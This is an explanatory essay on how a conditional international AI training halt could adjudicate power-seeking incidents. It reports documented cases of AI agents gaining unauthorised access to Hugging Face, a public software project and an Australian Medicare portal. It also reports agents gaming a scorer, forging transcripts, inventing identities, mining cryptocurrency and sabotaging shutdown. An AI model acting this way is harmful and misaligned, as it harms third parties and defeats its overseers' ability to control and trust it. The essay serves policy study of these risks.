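# Deciding whether a disputed AI incident was power-seeking under an international training halt

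## What a halt agreement would ask an adjudicator to decide

A halt agreement is a treaty or accord under which states stop frontier AI training, the large computing runs that produce the most capable new models. The halt can start immediately, as in the draft agreement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group, or it can start for all parties once a stated condition is met. The condition that matters here is power-seeking, in which an AI system acquires or keeps resources, access or influence beyond what its task and its principals (the people and organisations it works for) allow.

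No halt agreement of either sort exists. A conditional one would need someone to decide whether its condition had been met, and the states bound by that decision are rivals with different stakes in the answer and unequal access to the facts. The drafters should resolve this difficulty before anyone signs.

### Trigger and breach

Arms-control treaties deal mostly with breaches. A state that breaks a promise to do something, or not to do it, faces censure or sanctions. A conditional halt would instead start once an adjudicator made a finding, or formal decision, that a specified condition (the trigger) had occurred. The trigger can occur even if every state has kept every rule. Similarly, aviation regulators who ground all aircraft of one type after a crash want to know whether the fault could recur, even if no airline has done anything wrong.

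To establish a breach, an adjudicator has to identify a rule, show that a state's conduct fell short of it, and hear the state's excuses. Deciding whether an incident triggers a halt requires little of this, because the question is how the AI system behaved. It does not matter whether the laboratory had a licence or the government reported the incident within the hour, since neither is accused of wrongdoing. If the trigger is met, the halt applies equally to all parties, including states whose laboratories were not involved.

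The host state, the state under whose jurisdiction the AI system ran, is the most important witness, because the logs, the model and the engineers who wrote the task are probably all on its territory. It is also an interested party, because a finding of power-seeking would stop its laboratories, and the inquiry alone might expose commercial or military secrets. Courts know how to discount what defendants say in their own cause, but the host state is not accused of an offence, so the adjudicator would be relying on a witness with a strong interest in a negative finding.

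A state that accuses a rival of a breach risks little, but a state that claims an incident meets the trigger is asking for a halt to its own training as well. That may be a sign of good faith, though a weak one, because a state that is losing a race may have little to lose from a freeze, and a state with a hidden programme would give up less than it seemed to. These are inferences from how such an agreement would work, since no state has yet made such a claim.

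A single incident can involve both a breach and a trigger. Suppose the agreement obliges states to report incidents within a day and the host state waits a month. The delay is a breach, whatever the AI system was doing, but it does not settle whether the system sought power. An agreement that treated the two as the same would give governments a reason to hide incidents, because reporting one would mean admitting a breach.

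### The Beijing red line and the word "unduly"

The best-known short text on which drafters could base a trigger comes from scientists rather than governments. In March 2024, the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between leading researchers from China, North America and elsewhere, held a two-day meeting in Beijing where participants agreed on a list of red lines. The signatories include the Turing Award winners Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto, according to the organisers' list of participants, *International Dialogues on AI Safety*. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) addresses power-seeking in one sentence: "No AI system should take actions to unduly increase its power and influence."

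That sentence applies to AI systems, so a state does not violate it when a model crosses the line. The wording therefore suits a trigger better than a definition of breach. The signatories did propose duties for people and governments: large training runs would be registered, and developers would have to show convincingly that their systems will not cross the lines. A state could breach those duties if a treaty adopted them. The sanction the signatories had in mind was restricting access to global markets for countries whose regulations failed an international audit against global standards. They did not propose that a crossing should stop training everywhere.

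The meaning of the sentence depends almost entirely on "unduly". The word implies that some increases in power are acceptable, as they must be, because any useful agent gains some power, for example by spending a budget or logging in with a password. An adjudicator would therefore need a standard for deciding which increases are undue. That standard could be the instruction the agent received, what its laboratory permits in general, the law of the country where it ran, or the amount of power gained. These standards can give different answers. For example, a purchase may fall well within an account's spending limit but have nothing to do with the task. Two states could then accept every fact in the file and still disagree about whether the agent had crossed the line.

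The power-seeking red line is harder to adjudicate than its neighbours because it has neither a test of permission nor a threshold of harm. The line on replication prohibits any system that can copy or improve itself "without explicit human approval and assistance", and an adjudicator can look up whether a human gave approval. The line on cyberattacks sets a threshold of "serious financial losses or equivalent".

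It also differs from both in covering what a system *does* rather than what it is *able* to do. *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, the organisers' own account of the meeting, describes the proposal as a ban on developing systems that *can* seek power, among other things. Under that description, a laboratory test might be enough to show that a system had crossed the line before any incident, whereas the wording the scientists signed requires something to happen first.

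The definition at the start of this section compares an agent's actions with what the task and the principals allow, which is a modest improvement on asking whether it sought power "unduly". But nobody writes down everything that an agent may not do. A laboratory may also approve afterwards something it had never considered, particularly if the alternative is a worldwide halt. An adjudicator would have to insist on permissions that existed when the agent acted, and would still have to decide whether actions those permissions did not address were allowed.

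The signatories called for methods to "operationalize" the lines, or make them testable, before there was a meaningful risk of a system crossing one. Later the same year, IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, from a meeting in Venice, proposed that developers demonstrate to *domestic* authorities that their systems will not cross lines such as those from Beijing. That is a sensible way to regulate a laboratory, but in an international dispute the first official opinion on an incident would come from the host state. The scientists' more recent London Declaration, as Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* describes it, sets priorities for cyber and biological risks and treats loss of control over autonomous systems as a challenge still ahead.

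### Where Washington and Beijing stand

Governments have agreed on much less than a training halt. When President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, he and President Xi agreed that their governments should hold a dialogue on AI, a Chinese spokesman confirmed (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). The previous official dialogue was in May 2024, according to Xiao's *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026).

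Xi's state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September made the plan somewhat more specific. *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, lists as its seventh item a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange in November, and a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents. The White House announced both but called the subject "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI. Neither announcement mentions a halt, a finding about an incident, or a body to make such a finding.

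It is also unclear what the channel is for. American officials had earlier proposed alerts for incidents that amount to national security threats, but the White House fact sheet does not define an incident, as Stan (2026) pointed out in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, found it equally unclear what kind of notice each side would give.

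Specialists who spoke to VOA, the American state broadcaster, suggested different thresholds for a notice. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought a likely reason for one would be an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country, as OpenAI's agents had done at the AI platform Hugging Face that summer. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. Triolo added that each government would first need rules requiring its own companies to report to it. Even then, a notice would lead only to a conversation, so the two governments could leave its threshold vague, but they could hardly leave the trigger for a halt equally vague.

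According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on 10 November described a direct channel for the US and China to alert each other to serious incidents. He expected them to exchange good practice in testing models before release. He said the purpose was to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", and warned against illusions about the countries' differences.

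Neither the American nor the Chinese government has shown any interest in slowing down. In a September essay, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, called for a global slowdown and continued limits on chip sales to China. Trump replied that "whoever wins AI, wins", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Beijing hits back at calls to curb China's AI development* (2026). Guo Jiakun, the Chinese foreign ministry's spokesman, spoke of "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition", and the state-run *Global Times* called the essay a Cold War playbook. China objected at least partly to the chip limits, so its response was not necessarily a considered refusal of every possible slowdown.

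Each side thought the proposal would benefit the other. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) reports that Trump dismissed existential fears about AI as a "sick conspiracy" to help China, while Chinese officials and media saw Amodei's warnings as a device to help the United States. A complaint brought to an adjudicator under a halt agreement would meet the same suspicion.

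The tone has softened since, more in Beijing than in Washington. At the September summit, Xi spoke of guarding against the "misuse or malicious use" of AI, which concerns what people do with it. When he met Trump again in Shenzhen on 19 November, he spoke of ensuring that AI "remains under human control", according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). That comes closer to addressing power-seeking. Bessent said afterwards that the two presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI. VOA noted that no written statement after the talks included this agreement.

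On the same trip Trump declared his opposition to "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" the technology, though he added that "we have to watch it". His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had already said in September that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance", by which he presumably meant things like an international body with the power to stop American training runs. In late November Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, called for a pause in advanced AI development, but she was giving her own view, not the government's.

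### A hypothetical case

No halt agreement exists, so nobody has adjudicated a case under one. The case below is invented and deliberately undramatic.

A laboratory in State A gives a two-week research task to an AI agent, a model that can run programs and use online services by itself. During the task, the agent rents extra processors with the laboratory's payment account and copies files to a server in State B. When the task ends, it keeps an access key, a string of characters that lets the holder into a computer system. State A, the host state, says the laboratory scoped the task badly, while State B, the complaining state, says the agent was seeking power.

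State A's account is a benign reading, meaning an explanation of the incident that does not involve power-seeking, such as a badly specified task or a misconfigured test. The two states can agree that the agent acquired resources (the processors), placed files on a machine abroad, and kept a means of access. They dispute whether its task and its principals allowed this, and the answer may differ for each act.

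The usual thresholds help little here. Nobody has suffered serious harm, so the case doesn't meet Chan's test for a notice or cross the Beijing line on cyberattacks. Under Triolo's test, the outcome depends on whether the agent had permission to use the server. If the files included a copy of the agent itself, the line on replication would also apply. Otherwise only the power-seeking line remains, and the adjudicator would have to decide whether the agent increased its power "unduly".

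State A and State B both have evidence and a stake in the case. The server is in State B, which might prefer not to disclose all the records it holds. A halt agreement would presumably divide the work between a technical body, whose expert staff would gather and assess evidence, and a political body, made up of states that would vote on a finding or its consequences. Both bodies would face the following questions.

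1. Could the same acts come from a careless instruction and from power-seeking, and what would tell the two apart?
2. How would the logs, the payment records and the server's contents reach the technical body, and how would it know that neither state had altered them?
3. How does the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear material around the world, get from an unexplained anomaly to a formal finding, and how much of its method would carry over to an AI agent?
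4. What have rival states done under other arms-control treaties when they agreed on an event and disagreed on its meaning?
5. Who should classify the incident: State A, the technical body, the political body or some outside panel?
6. How strong must the evidence be before anyone may make a finding (the standard of proof), and which side loses if the evidence settles nothing (the burden of proof)?
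7. How should the costs of error affect that standard, when one error is a false halt, ordered after an incident that was not power-seeking, and the other is a missed trigger, a real case of power-seeking after which no halt follows?
8. May anyone order a provisional halt, a short and limited stop while the case is still open, and what would let training start again after a full one?

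## Why one incident supports both a benign and an alarming reading

Processors, money, passwords and spare copies of files help with almost any goal. An agent that seeks power will collect them, but an agent with a difficult task and careless instructions may too. Researchers call this instrumental convergence because agents with quite different goals converge on the same intermediate steps. State A and State B can therefore look at the same rented processors, copied files and leftover key and each reach its preferred reading without distorting the facts.

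### Six explanations for the same acts

The adjudicator in the hypothetical case would have to choose among at least six explanations, or find some combination of them.

1. Power-seeking: the agent acquired the processors, the server space or the key although its task and its principals did not allow it.
2. Exploitation of a scoring rule: the agent's training or test rewarded a number that stood in for good research, and the extra resources helped to raise the number.
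3. Ambiguous instructions: nobody told the agent what it could spend or what it should delete, or two of its instructions conflicted.
4. A misconfigured test: an engineer set a task that had no permitted solution, or left open a connection that should have been closed.
5. A human operator acting through the agent: an employee or an intruder gave the orders, and the agent carried them out.
6. Provocation by a rival: someone working for another state planted instructions, or a tempting opportunity, where the agent would find them.

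These explanations overlap. A misconfigured test can make a task impossible, and the agent can respond by exploiting the scoring rule and taking unauthorized access in the process. Taking that access is power-seeking under the earlier definition, whatever the agent wanted it for. Many people use the term more narrowly, for an AI system with a lasting drive towards power whatever its task. Drafters have to pick one meaning, because the same evidence can meet the broad definition and fall well short of the narrow one.

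### The Hugging Face attack

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had attacked its systems. The company had reported the intrusion to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible. Five days later OpenAI announced that its own models had carried out the attack, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

The early explanations were benign. OpenAI said the models had acted "in pursuit of solving the evaluation problem", and Fortune (2026) reported in July that they had been searching Hugging Face's datasets for answers to a test called ExploitGym. Adrien Carreira, who helped write the technical account for Hugging Face, the victim, also thought the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

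On 26 August, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) published a fuller and stranger account, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Two of them were on the staff of METR, which evaluates AI models, and one was from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They had spent six days at OpenAI's offices, and they drew on about 1,300 transcripts (records of what each agent did and wrote) and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged.

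OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, which asks an agent to break into a piece of software through one specified weakness. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another. An estimated 30 to 40% of the tasks are impossible because the specified weakness does not allow a break-in. Agents with impossible tasks began looking for ways to cheat, and about 1,200 agents ended up sharing an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

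Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents mainly wanted to understand the scorer, the program that would mark their work, and cared less about stealing answer keys. They had AI analysts tag the apparent motives of 100 agents that joined during the peak hour, with several tags allowed for each agent. The analysts tagged 97 agents as seeking information about the scorer or access to it, 89 as seeking task solutions or other agents' records, 66 as having a broader interest in shared infrastructure or credentials, and 21 as wanting to help their peers. When asked to name one main motive, the analysts chose the scorer for roughly 60% of the agents. The investigators had no time to check these tags carefully.

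The agents also wrongly believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and reject any solution reached by a forbidden route. OpenAI had no such check, so the agents could have passed with a shortcut they had found within hours.

All of this looks like the exploitation of a scoring rule on an enormous scale, but some of the evidence fits that explanation badly. Certain agents knowingly risked failing their own tasks so that others could learn about the scorer, which is odd for an agent chasing its own score (although some of them believed their score was already lost). Many recognised that Hugging Face was outside their task. One wrote: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A search of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that did. On the other hand, the agents often reasoned about getting past automated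 security checks, but only rarely and weakly about hiding from people.

The attack also followed earlier incidents. OpenAI wrote in its technical report that the agents had communicated with one another unexpectedly in May, and that an agent had compromised an internal system in the weeks before the attack. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the company had missed or failed to act on several warning signs. A badly built test can explain a single incident more easily than repeated behavior. The scope METR had agreed with OpenAI did not cover whether the attack was part of a broader pattern.

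People who accepted the same facts still classified them differently. On the blog Planned Obsolescence, one of the three investigators, speaking in a personal capacity, called the incident "a major warning shot". A commenter suggested the simpler explanation that the system was trying very hard to complete its task, and that communicating, hiding information and influencing the evaluator were useful ways to do that. These two readings do not really contradict each other. The attack would have met a trigger that covered any unauthorised gain in access, whatever the agents wanted the access for, but METR's evidence would not have been enough to meet one that required a lasting drive towards power.

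### Faulty tests, intruders and rivals

In the same month, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, had a smaller incident. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity exercise with seven models. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two, both in a single run. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several identities to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. When someone challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the code.

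AISI blamed its own set-up for part of this. Its staff had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' safety filters, and they had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a misconfigured prompt led the agent to believe, wrongly, that the exercise had no solution within its limits. In some other runs, the agent had the instructions it needed to solve the exercise properly but misbehaved anyway.

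The difference between models also suggests that the set-up was only part of the cause. AISI's figures imply that nine of the 43 Mythos 5 runs went wrong, compared with one of 35 for GPT-5.6 Sol and none of the 44 runs by the other five models. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because less capable models may have been unable to do such things, and the misconfigured prompts may not have been evenly distributed across the models.

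In *Let It Flow* (2025), a team at Alibaba, the Chinese technology company, described an incident that occurred while it was training an agent called ROME. The company's cloud firewall flagged a burst of violations from the training servers, including attempts to reach the internal network and traffic typical of cryptocurrency mining. Here too, the researchers first suspected misconfigured network controls or an intruder. When the alerts kept returning at irregular intervals, they compared the firewall's timestamps with their training records and found that the suspicious traffic consistently coincided with episodes in which the agent was running code. The agent had opened a remote connection to an outside address and diverted processors from training to mining.

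No prompt had asked for either action, and the tasks required neither. ROME is therefore the closest real parallel to the hypothetical case, and a benign reading is hard to sustain if power-seeking is defined broadly. The researchers called the events "instrumental side effects" of reinforcement learning, a form of training in which an agent tries many actions and learns to repeat those that earn a reward. But their account includes none of the agent's written reasoning and no count of the episodes, so the agent might have stumbled into mining while trying commands almost blindly, or it might have chosen mining because it had worked out that money would be useful.

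It was sensible to suspect an intruder, though there turned out not to be one. Someone who controls an agent can make it do almost anything in the agent's name. If that person had authority over the agent, its principals allowed the act and the trigger would not be met, though the host state might have committed a breach. People may also suspect a human motive without any evidence that a person caused the incident. The law firm Pinsent Masons noted that after the British disclosure, some commentators wondered whether the incidents were a stunt to show off the developers' products.

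None of these incidents involved provocation by a rival state, but one could. The agent in AISI's exercise planted hidden instructions for other AI systems to follow, and a government could do the same to a rival's agent. In the hypothetical case, State A might well claim that State B had baited the server.

Proof that someone planted bait would not settle the inquiry, because what the agent did with the bait matters more than who planted it. If the planted text told the agent to copy files and it obeyed, the incident shows that outsiders can steer the agent. If someone only left a password where the agent could find it, and the agent took it against its instructions, the incident shows that the agent itself can break its instructions to gain access, and other agents of the same type might do the same with no rival involved.

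### What action logs can settle

Logs are most useful for establishing what happened and who or what did it. Alibaba's researchers could rule out an intruder because they had records from both the firewall and the agent. Hugging Face had records only from its own side. It reconstructed more than 17,000 events but still did not know which model had caused them, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). State B, with its single server, would be in Hugging Face's position.

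The reason for an act is much harder to find in a log than the act itself. The entry for a rented processor looks the same under all six explanations. Records of what ran on the processor afterwards are more useful, because an agent that rented it for research ought to have run research on it.

A capable agent can also falsify the record. Some of OpenAI's agents learned to make a transcript show one command while a different one ran. Wijk and colleagues found clear evidence of this in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the set. Every case they found was a small and obvious test, and the agents' stated aim was to fool the scorer rather than human readers. The investigators could not rule out subtler cases, since a successful forgery might leave no trace. Their transcripts also covered only a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board. An adjudicator should give more weight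 to records the agent could not reach, such as a payment company's.

### What written reasoning adds

Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act. This is the nearest thing to direct evidence of motive. Wanting to understand the scorer and wanting the answers both led the agents to the same datasets, so METR relied almost entirely on the chain of thought to tell these motives apart. The agents' reasoning was surprisingly candid, even though they put great effort into falsifying the record of their actions. The investigators suggested this may be because OpenAI tries to avoid training its models on their chains of thought, so the agents had not learned to worry about someone reading them.

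Models' written reasoning may not stay this candid. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that the reasoning of its newer model, GPT-6 Astra, had become harder to monitor. A halt agreement would add pressure to make reasoning less revealing, because something incriminating written by one laboratory's model could stop training worldwide. A cautious laboratory might train its models to write blandly, without necessarily changing what they do. Drafters would be unwise to make the trigger depend on evidence that the parties can degrade.

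Even a complete and legible chain of thought may mislead, because it need not reflect the process that produced the action. It may also be unclear on the point in dispute. AISI tried to establish whether its agents knew they were dealing with real people or thought they were in a fictional exercise, and the results so far are mixed. If an agent thought the exercise was fictional, its actions arguably reveal less about how it would treat people it believed were real.

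Many of the OpenAI transcripts also ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, and no team of people could have read them in six days. Wijk and colleagues delegated most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in the attack. They found that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. One agent, for example, had submitted a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under an innocent label. The AI analyst did not explicitly describe this as deceptive, and a second analyst then suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, partly because the other agents had approved the change. The investigators noticed no deliberate lying by the analysts but were not confident they would have detected it. In an international dispute, the complaining state would have good grounds to reject an analysis by a model of the same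 make as the one under investigation.

### Reruns with one instruction changed

A laboratory can rerun the same model in the same situation with one instruction changed and see whether the behaviour disappears. If it does, the original wording was part of the cause. In the best-known example, Palisade Research, an AI safety group, gave models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. OpenAI's o3 often sabotaged the shutdown mechanism, and sometimes did so even when it had been told in advance to let the shutdown happen.

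In their 2025 reply, *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, Google DeepMind researchers built a similar test and ran Gemini 2.5 Pro through 1,000 episodes under each of several conditions.

| Condition | Episodes in which the model complied at once |
|---|---|
| No advance warning of a shutdown | 7% |
| Advance warning, with an instruction to comply | 84% |
| Clear statement that the shutdown takes precedence over all other instructions | 100% |
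| The same statement, plus news that the model will be wiped and replaced | 100% |
| Shutdown request only after the maths is finished | 100% |

Google DeepMind counted any action other than immediately asking for the next problem as non-compliance, even a harmless look around the file system, so the 7% compliance rate does not mean that the model sabotaged the other 93%. Palisade counted only successful sabotage. With the clarified instructions, o3 and its smaller relative o4-mini also made no attempt to avoid shutdown in 500 episodes each.

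The model's reasoning supported the same conclusion. It raised the possibility that the shutdown notice was part of the puzzle in a third of the non-compliant episodes without a warning, and in 89% of the much smaller number with one. The researchers concluded that ambiguous instructions explained the resistance better than a survival drive did, though they did not rule out a mild preference for survival. Since Google makes Gemini, they were in something like a host state's position, but they published enough detail for others to dispute their conclusion.

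In the discussion below the post, a critic objected that the clear instruction had merely outweighed the reasoning behind the model's resistance. The critic argued that the model could still work out that staying switched on helps with its task, and that it would do so for many other tasks. One of the researchers answered that resisting shutdown to finish one assigned task is different from a general tendency to preserve oneself, and that the experiment gave no evidence of the general tendency. The critic already considered the task-bound reasoning dangerous. Their disagreement resembles the one between the broad and narrow meanings of power-seeking, and rerunning the same test would not resolve it.

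The result of a rerun also depends on who writes the new instruction. Palisade tried several clarifications, including one saying that shutdown "should take priority over literally any other instruction". Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted* reports that resistance mostly fell but did not vanish, and that in xAI's Grok 4 it rose from 93% to 97%. Google DeepMind also found Palisade's wording less effective when it tried it in its own test. In a dispute, State A would look for a wording that stops the behaviour and State B for one that does not, and both might succeed. Both states should have to submit their wordings before anyone runs the model.

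Later experiments have not settled the matter. Fortune (2026) reported in April that another Google DeepMind team had found almost no scheming or sabotage for self-preservation once it removed language stressing the importance of the goal. However, a team from Berkeley and Santa Cruz had used no such language, and Gemini 3 Flash still disabled the shutdown mechanism of another AI model, with which it had a friendly history, in 99.7% of trials. Such language therefore does not seem to explain sabotage to protect another model, even if it explains sabotage for self-preservation.

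Rare behaviour is also hard to rule out by testing. Zero failures in 1,000 episodes is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true failure rate of up to about 0.3%. At that rate, ten thousand agents would produce about thirty failures.

It may be impossible to rerun a real incident faithfully. About 95% of the agents in the Hugging Face attack ran on an internal research model, which OpenAI afterwards deactivated and encrypted. METR's investigators could not query it, and OpenAI said that its own researchers couldn't either. Even with access to the model, investigators would have had to recreate many agents influencing one another. METR has proposed that investigators also ask whether an agent would have done something worse in other circumstances, and whether particular training runs had reinforced the misbehaviour. According to The Decoder, METR warned that a full investigation of this kind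 could take weeks or months.

### Behaviour after the task ends

An agent that gathers resources only to finish a task has no use for them once the task is over. If it hands them back or accepts being switched off, that supports the benign reading. Google DeepMind's last condition tested this, and all three models passed every time. If the agent keeps using what it gathered, ambiguous task instructions become a poor explanation.

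Investigators seldom get to see what an agent does with the access it gains. A large fraction of the OpenAI agents stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, probably because an outside process killed them, so nobody knows what they would have done with their access to Hugging Face. A host state that discovers an incident will usually switch the agent off, and it would be reckless not to, but investigators then can't observe what the agent would have done next.

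When agents work for one another, it can also be hard to tell when a task has ended. In AISI's exercise, one agent left behind accounts and instructions that later agents found and used. Some of OpenAI's agents arranged for information about the scorer to reach the others after their own runs ended, which could not have improved their results. An adjudicator who looks at a single agent might see only untidiness and miss that the group had kept the resources.

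People often leave passwords active for years after a project closes, and an agent may likewise keep its access because nobody told it to clean up. Keeping access is therefore much weaker evidence of power-seeking than using it.

### The evidence in the hypothetical case

The table lists what the technical body might discover beyond the facts both states accept, which reading each discovery would favour, and how it could mislead.

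| Possible discovery | Reading it favours | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| The rented processors ran only the assigned research | Benign: ambiguous instructions about spending | The agent could have meant to use them for something else later |
| The processors ran work unrelated to the task | Power-seeking | An employee or intruder may have given the order |
| The copied files were research data | Benign: an unrequested backup | A backup abroad also puts the data beyond the laboratory's control |
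| The copied files included the agent itself | Power-seeking | The task may have required a copy of the whole system |
| The agent's reasoning dwelt on how the laboratory would score its work | Exploitation of a scoring rule | The agent may still have taken access that nobody allowed |
| The task was impossible within the original computing budget | Benign: a misconfigured test | AISI's agents sometimes misbehaved when the task was solvable |
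| In reruns with a clear spending limit, the agent rents nothing | Benign: ambiguous instructions | Another wording may give another result, or the agent may recognise a test |
| An engineer's account sent the agent orders just before the copying | A human operator | Someone may have stolen the account, or the agent may have used it |
| A file on State B's server contained hidden instructions for AI agents | Provocation by a rival | State A could have planted the file, or the agent may never have read it |
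| The key stayed active, but nobody used it after the two weeks | Slightly favours power-seeking | Nobody told the agent to delete it |
| The agent used the key after the two weeks | Power-seeking | A scheduled program may have run on without any new decision by the agent |

Neither state has the better case on the agreed facts alone. A neutral expert should be swayed most by finding out what the rented processors ran and whether the agent used the key after its task ended. The expert could establish both largely from the processor company's records and the server's, without relying on the agent's explanation.

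## How evidence would be reported, shared and authenticated

The records that would be most useful for settling the hypothetical case belong to a processor company, the laboratory in State A and whoever runs the server in State B. Before an adjudicator sees any of them, someone has to notice the incident, the laboratory has to tell its government, and that government has to tell other states. Someone also has to keep the files intact, let outsiders examine them and show that they are genuine. Almost everyone involved has a reason to delay or to share information selectively.

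### The Medicare portal incident

Australia has the best-documented example of delay so far. In June 2026 OpenAI asked an experimental internal model to find government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in Victorian communities. The model had trouble finding the figure and took actions the company had not authorised, according to the statement quoted in IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026). It found a way into the non-public part of the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a website run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for the national health insurance scheme. It then ran commands, retrieved internal files and wrote its own files there. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached anyone's medical records.

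The incident would meet a broadly worded trigger, even though the agent seems to have been after one harmless statistic throughout.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* describes what happened next, using almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government gave to parliament in November. The source for the 1 September meeting in the table below is Antena 3's *Culmea ironiei*, a Romanian report that relays The Guardian's reporting.

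| Date in Australia | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident |
| 1 September | Sam Altman, OpenAI's head, meets Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles and does not mention it |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public inbox for security tips |
| 11 September | Services Australia reads the email |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the weakness, tells the Australian Signals Directorate (the digital intelligence agency) and takes the portal offline |
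| 19 September | The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute are told |
| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announces the breach |

*Australia says OpenAI took 84 days to email*, from Tom's Hardware, counts the delay from 18 June, which was still the date in the United States when the agent gained access.

The longest part of the delay was about the first eight weeks, when apparently nobody at OpenAI had noticed the breach. The company found it only because the Hugging Face attack had prompted a review of billions of past runs. A rule that laboratories must report within a day of discovery would not have shortened those eight weeks. It might even discourage laboratories from looking too hard, since the deadline applies only once they find something. Laboratories therefore need a duty to monitor as well as a duty to report. OpenAI said its present monitoring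 would have caught the activity and alerted staff at once.

The next four weeks of delay were OpenAI's choice. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that the company attributed them to "validating and investigating the facts". Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026) reports that OpenAI later conceded it should have shared preliminary findings sooner.

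The company's reason had some merit, because first accounts are often wrong. In its email, OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, such as passwords and keys, but the statement it published on 28 September listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved. In between, officials repeated the first version in a briefing for the responsible minister. Marles had also described the agents' contact with three other Australian websites as apparently "entirely normal", but OpenAI disclosed in its statement that agents had found and used an exposed access key at one of them, a Victorian health service. An adjudicator should ask for an early notice marked as preliminary and a fuller one later, and should keep both, because the changes between them may be informative.

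Delay continued after the notice arrived. Services Australia checked the inbox once a day, and the news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office. The agency's head of information security told the minister's office that he would ask OpenAI to agree that neither side would publish anything without the other's consent. So the victim of an incident may want to control what is published as much as the laboratory does. In the hypothetical case, State B could keep quiet about its server until it suited State B to complain.

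### Duties to report

Six days after its email to Services Australia, OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, a voluntary scheme for disclosing behaviour that departs from a model's intended goals, instructions or safety limits. Any employee may flag a case for the company's safety and alignment teams to assess. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* gives the timetable as six business days for simple cases, twelve for those that need a minor investigation, and no fixed period for complex ones.

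The complex track covers incidents that affect third parties. The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026) confirms that the Hugging Face attack would have gone on this track. The cases most likely to reach an international adjudicator therefore have no deadline, although OpenAI intends to publish an initial notice of incidents on this track as soon as possible. OpenAI released six reports along with the framework, but none covered the Medicare incident.

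A laboratory can also withhold an incident by deciding that it does not count as one. OpenAI's agents hijacked a dormant German wiki in the spring of 2026, and company officials knew but chose not to disclose it. The company later said the episode was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain*. OpenAI acknowledged some other incidents only after outsiders had reported them. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* notes that Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese developer Moonshot AI have also disclosed incidents months late. Neither Washington nor Beijing could therefore count on prompt notice from its own companies.

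Australia is moving towards a legal duty to report AI incidents, but more slowly than the headlines suggest. On 10 November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review into the Medicare incident, and CNA's *Australia tightens AI oversight rules after OpenAI agent breached government website* reported that AI companies would have to tell the government immediately when their models went rogue. But the recommendation, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), asks the government only to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting". EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) noted that it sets no rule or start date. The government did not release the review's findings.

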